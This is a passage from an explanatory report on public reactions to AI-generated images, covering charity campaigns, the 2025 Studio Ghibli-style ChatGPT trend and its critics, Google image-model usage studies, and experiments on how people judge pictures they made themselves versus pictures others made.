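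Abbas gives no amounts, and the account seems inconsistent. Both kinds of image had equal budgets and a similar price per thousand showings, so they should have appeared about equally often, but Abbas says the AI-generated ones appeared considerably more. The general result still agrees with the other evidence from unlabelled advertisements, in which people did not clearly avoid pictures they had no reason to suspect.

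Labelling images as AI-generated does not prevent complaints. Researchers at the University of East Anglia studied 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International and WWF, and more than 400 public comments on them. The organisations had captioned 85% of the images as AI-generated. Even so, 141 comments were about the ethics of AI or whether the image was authentic, 122 were about its quality, and only 80 were about the cause. The researchers conclude that AI draws attention away from the cause, but they would need comments on comparable photographs to show how much, because people also argue about other things under charities' posts.

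Reactions also depended on the picture's purpose. Some people criticised WWF Denmark for using energy-intensive AI to promote sustainability, while others welcomed AI-generated pictures that spared vulnerable people from posing for a camera. A charity can claim that its AI-generated picture protects the person in the story, but that reason doesn't apply to a picture of a fruit stall.

Explaining why AI was used may help. MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*, a blog post for fundraisers, summarises 2026 experiments by Zhao, Zhou and Chen. When a charity's Facebook appeal carried a note that its image was AI-generated, clicks fell by about 25%. In a later test, not specifically about images, the charity said it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children", and disclosing AI no longer did harm. Bedford's council also said that its campaign would cost taxpayers nothing, but only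 after people had complained.

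## People who make their own AI images: the Studio Ghibli-style craze of 2025

Many people make AI-generated pictures for themselves, and some are very fond of the results. The best-known craze began on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to its chatbot, ChatGPT. Within days, people were using it to redraw photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*.

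People could upload a picture to ChatGPT and ask for a Ghibli-style version. Janu Lingeswaran, who lives near Aachen in Germany, tried it with a photo of his three-year-old cat, Mali. "I really fell in love with the result," he told the Associated Press, and he was thinking of printing it and hanging it on the wall (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images*, published in Fortune). Other people redrew famous internet jokes, such as "Disaster Girl", a photograph of a small girl smiling in front of a burning house. *ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (Mouriquand, 2025) also mentions versions of historic photographs, film scenes and recent political moments.

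OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that over 130 million users created more than 700 million images in the first week, or roughly five each. These totals cover every kind of picture, and OpenAI does not say how many were in the Ghibli style. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* reports that ChatGPT gained a million users an hour at its peak.

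### Objections from artists and fans

Many critics quoted Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, who is known for hand-drawn films. In 2016 he called an AI demonstration "an insult to life itself". The demonstration showed a writhing body dragging itself along by its head, not cartoon portraits like those of 2025. Its makers thought the movement might suit a zombie, and it reminded Miyazaki of a disabled friend who struggles to do a high five. But he also said that he would never want to use the technology in his own work. The National (2025) argues that OpenAI insulted him by letting people copy the look of his films after he had made his dislike clear.

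OpenAI had set ChatGPT to refuse requests for the style of a living artist but allowed "broader studio styles". TechRadar's *I refuse to jump on ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli image generator bandwagon* points out that Miyazaki is still alive. The rule therefore did little to protect his style, since users could get the look of his films by naming the studio.

Karla Ortiz, an artist who grew up with Miyazaki's films and is suing other image-generator companies, accused OpenAI of using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products. The lawyer Josh Weigensberg told the Associated Press that copyright does not generally protect a style, but that a generated picture could still copy specific elements of a film. He added that it might matter whether OpenAI had permission to train on the studio's work. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had a licence.

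According to the Daily Dot, the trend irritated Miyazaki fans and opponents of AI, and people who belonged to both groups were "outright furious". None of these objections is about the pictures looking wrong. A Ghibli-style portrait is also unlikely to fall into the uncanny valley, because people don't expect a drawing to pass for a living person.

For *An insult to life itself* (2025), Benton, Choi and Luo used monitoring software to study 129,000 social media posts about "Ghibli AI" from 21 March to 8 April. The software found 514.3% more negative posts than positive ones. That is about six to one, although the researchers give the ratio as seven to one in their text. Yet the software detected joy more often than any other emotion. The researchers suggest that people may have been uncomfortable with the pictures and amused by them at the same time. The joy and the hostility could also have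 come from different people.

The search probably made opinion look more hostile than it was, because people arguing about the trend have more reason to write "Ghibli AI" than people sharing a picture of a cat. In the image generator's first week alone, ChatGPT users made more than 5,000 images for every post in the study, so most of them cannot have written one of these posts.

### A later wave from Google

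Later in 2025 Google released Nano Banana, an image model that can combine several pictures and keep a person's face recognisable from one image to the next. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that people made more than 200 million images within a week of the launch. By May 2026 the total had passed 50 billion. At the first week's pace, the total would have been under 8 billion, so people used the tool much more after the novelty had passed.

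Tucker-Ray and colleagues at Google examined 2.1 million conversations from early 2026. To protect users' privacy, they did not read the requests or look at the pictures. Software grouped the conversations and described each group, with random noise added to the statistics so that nobody could identify an individual conversation.

One group of users wanted pictures of themselves crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. Others put themselves in Brazil football shirts, gave people bald heads or made birthday cards. Nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral pictures involved people. But the researchers kept only the recreational groups that matched trends already in the news or on social media, so this figure may not hold for all pictures people make for fun.

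### What people enjoy

Pictures of people are popular, which suggests that much of the appeal is seeing yourself or someone you love in a new setting. Some of these pictures show scenes that no camera could capture. Google's researchers mention celebrities sharing pictures of themselves hugging their younger selves. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, describes members making couple portraits of themselves with their chatbot partners.

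A craze also gives people something to join. A Ghibli-style picture of a cat is more fun to share when friends know the films and have made pictures of their own. The anime-style World Cup videos on Instagram also relied on shared references. Chowdhury and Chang found that three series, *Blue Lock*, *Naruto* and *One Piece*, made up 60% of the anime titles named in captions.

Humour is harder to measure because the software counted only explicit requests for absurdity or humour. These were among the rarest features of the social and viral conversations in Google's data. Even in Argentina, which had the highest rate of any country, they appeared in only 2.6% of all the conversations studied. A request to see a friend bald, for example, is probably a joke, but the software wouldn't count it unless the person said so.

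Image generators also let people make pictures they could not draw, and for some this becomes a serious hobby. *The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023) studied prolific users of early text-to-image programs and found that they treated the written prompt as part of the artwork. Some wrote prompts with gaps for other people to fill in, and some searched the internet for similar pictures to check that theirs were original.

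Making pictures with AI is not always satisfying, though. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in Britain and the United States. People felt less authentic about creative work they had made with AI than about work they had made without it. They also reported less positive feeling and more guilt, shame and disgust. This seems to be partly because they felt they had put less love into the AI-assisted work.

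These results may not apply to much of the Ghibli craze. Someone who cannot draw has no hand-drawn portrait of their cat to compare with ChatGPT's version, and may simply be pleased to have a portrait.

### An instant camera that changes the scene

In *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI*, Yin, Chiang and Xiao (2026) looked more closely at how it feels to make such pictures. They built the UnReality Camera, which resembles an old Polaroid. The user points it at a scene, describes aloud how the picture should look, chooses one of four styles and presses a button. An image generator alters the photograph to fit the description, and about a minute later a small printer produces the result as a sticker.

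Fifteen people aged 18 to 48 tried the camera in and around the researchers' university, taking seven to ten pictures each. How much they enjoyed a picture depended a good deal on what they had expected. One person said "I am hungry" to the camera with no picture in mind and found the result fun. Another said he was tired and heading home, and the camera turned a staircase into something like an underground train. People who wanted a specific change were more often frustrated. One said the AI's version was rarely better than what he had imagined.

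This may also help explain why football supporters react so badly to a distorted badge, where a surprise can only be a mistake.

Waiting for the print added suspense, and holding the print made some people feel that the picture was theirs. One participant liked that only one copy existed. Another did not consider the pictures art, because she felt she had too little control over them. A participant who enjoyed the surprises said the pictures were "all creepy in their own way", which the researchers understood as praise.

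The study cannot show how much of the pleasure came from AI, because nobody used an ordinary instant camera for comparison. A new gadget that prints stickers might be fun without AI. The researchers also paid the participants and walked around with them, which may have made their comments kinder. The camera used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator, and a newer one might follow instructions better but surprise people less.

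### When strange pictures are funny

People can also enjoy strange pictures that they did not make. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. The images came from prompts that people had written to provoke image generators into producing something unsafe. Each participant saw about 50 images with their prompts and could add comments.

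Participants left 5,372 comments. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, compared with 62 for sadness and 13 for disgust. One person wrote that a baby looked "demonic". Some used the word "uncanny" for disfigured faces and for bizarre combinations such as a "tree man". But other pictures, including some with visible distortions, made people laugh. "This is extremely funny," one participant wrote. Another dismissed a distorted face as harmless.

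The figures do not show how people usually react to AI-generated images, because the pictures came from deliberately provocative instructions and asking about harm encourages people to look for something frightening. The quoted comments show that an odd picture need not be unpleasant, which an eeriness rating alone could miss. For example, a viewer might rate a picture of a three-armed man as very strange and still send it to a friend as a joke. The comments do not show whether the same picture amused one person and scared another.

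People who make pictures can also become fond of the faults in them, unlike a restaurant customer who sees a circular shrimp on a menu. Some users in *The Prompt Artists* turned glitches into personal styles, and members of the Reddit community treated mistakes in their couple portraits with humour and affection.

### Do people prefer the images they make themselves?

These cases suggest that people like AI-generated images they make themselves but dislike those that organisations make for them. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The closest study, *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024), compared participants' opinions of their own AI-generated images with their opinions of each other's.

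The researchers held an online art competition with 432 people. Some used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make a portrait, a landscape or an abstract picture, and then scored it from 0 to 10. Two other groups, only one of which had also made pictures for the competition, scored the same pictures. The makers of the ten highest-scoring pictures each won $25.

When the scores decided who won the money, participants judged their own pictures much more favourably than other people's. They also tended to rate their own creativity and effort more highly, but not their skill. Everyone knew that AI had made all the pictures, so a general dislike of AI cannot explain the gap.

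Participants may have scored their own pictures generously partly because they were competing for money. People also tend to overvalue things they make without AI, so the effect may have little to do with image generators. The experiment supports the idea that people favour their own pictures, but it provides little evidence about how they judge pictures from a company or a council, because the other pictures came from fellow participants.

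To separate pride in one's own work from dislike of companies using AI, researchers could ask people to make a picture with AI and rate it, then ask others to rate the same picture. They would tell a random half of the others that a private individual had made it and the rest that a company had, then compare both groups' ratings with the makers' own.

The public disputes only partly support the idea. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns* (2025) describes a Ghibli-style picture that the White House posted during the craze, showing a weeping woman whom immigration agents had recently arrested. The picture made Ortiz angrier still, but a picture of an arrest would probably have caused more anger than a picture of a cat no matter who posted it. Ortiz had also already objected to the craze when ordinary people were making the pictures.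 And the World Cup videos drew hundreds of millions of views, although most viewers had no part in making them.

### Why usage figures do not measure approval

The totals from OpenAI and Google count every image, including the dozens that one person can make while trying to get a good one. In the social and viral conversations that Google studied, people were about twice as likely to start again with nearly the same request as to ask for a small change. Some may have disliked the first picture, and others may have wanted to see what else they would get.

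The totals also include pictures that people make for practical reasons. Among them, Google's researchers found floor plans, chemistry diagrams and product photographs for online shops. A shopkeeper who uses AI to put a handbag on a white background because it is cheap may not like AI-generated images in general.

The figures also leave out people who don't use image generators, so they can't show how many avoid them on purpose and how many have never heard of them. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of people on decentralised social media, quotes a participant who stays away out of concern for artists: "I honestly really avoid doing generative AI art".

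And as the surveys of young adults suggest, people who do use the tools may still object when a business does the same.
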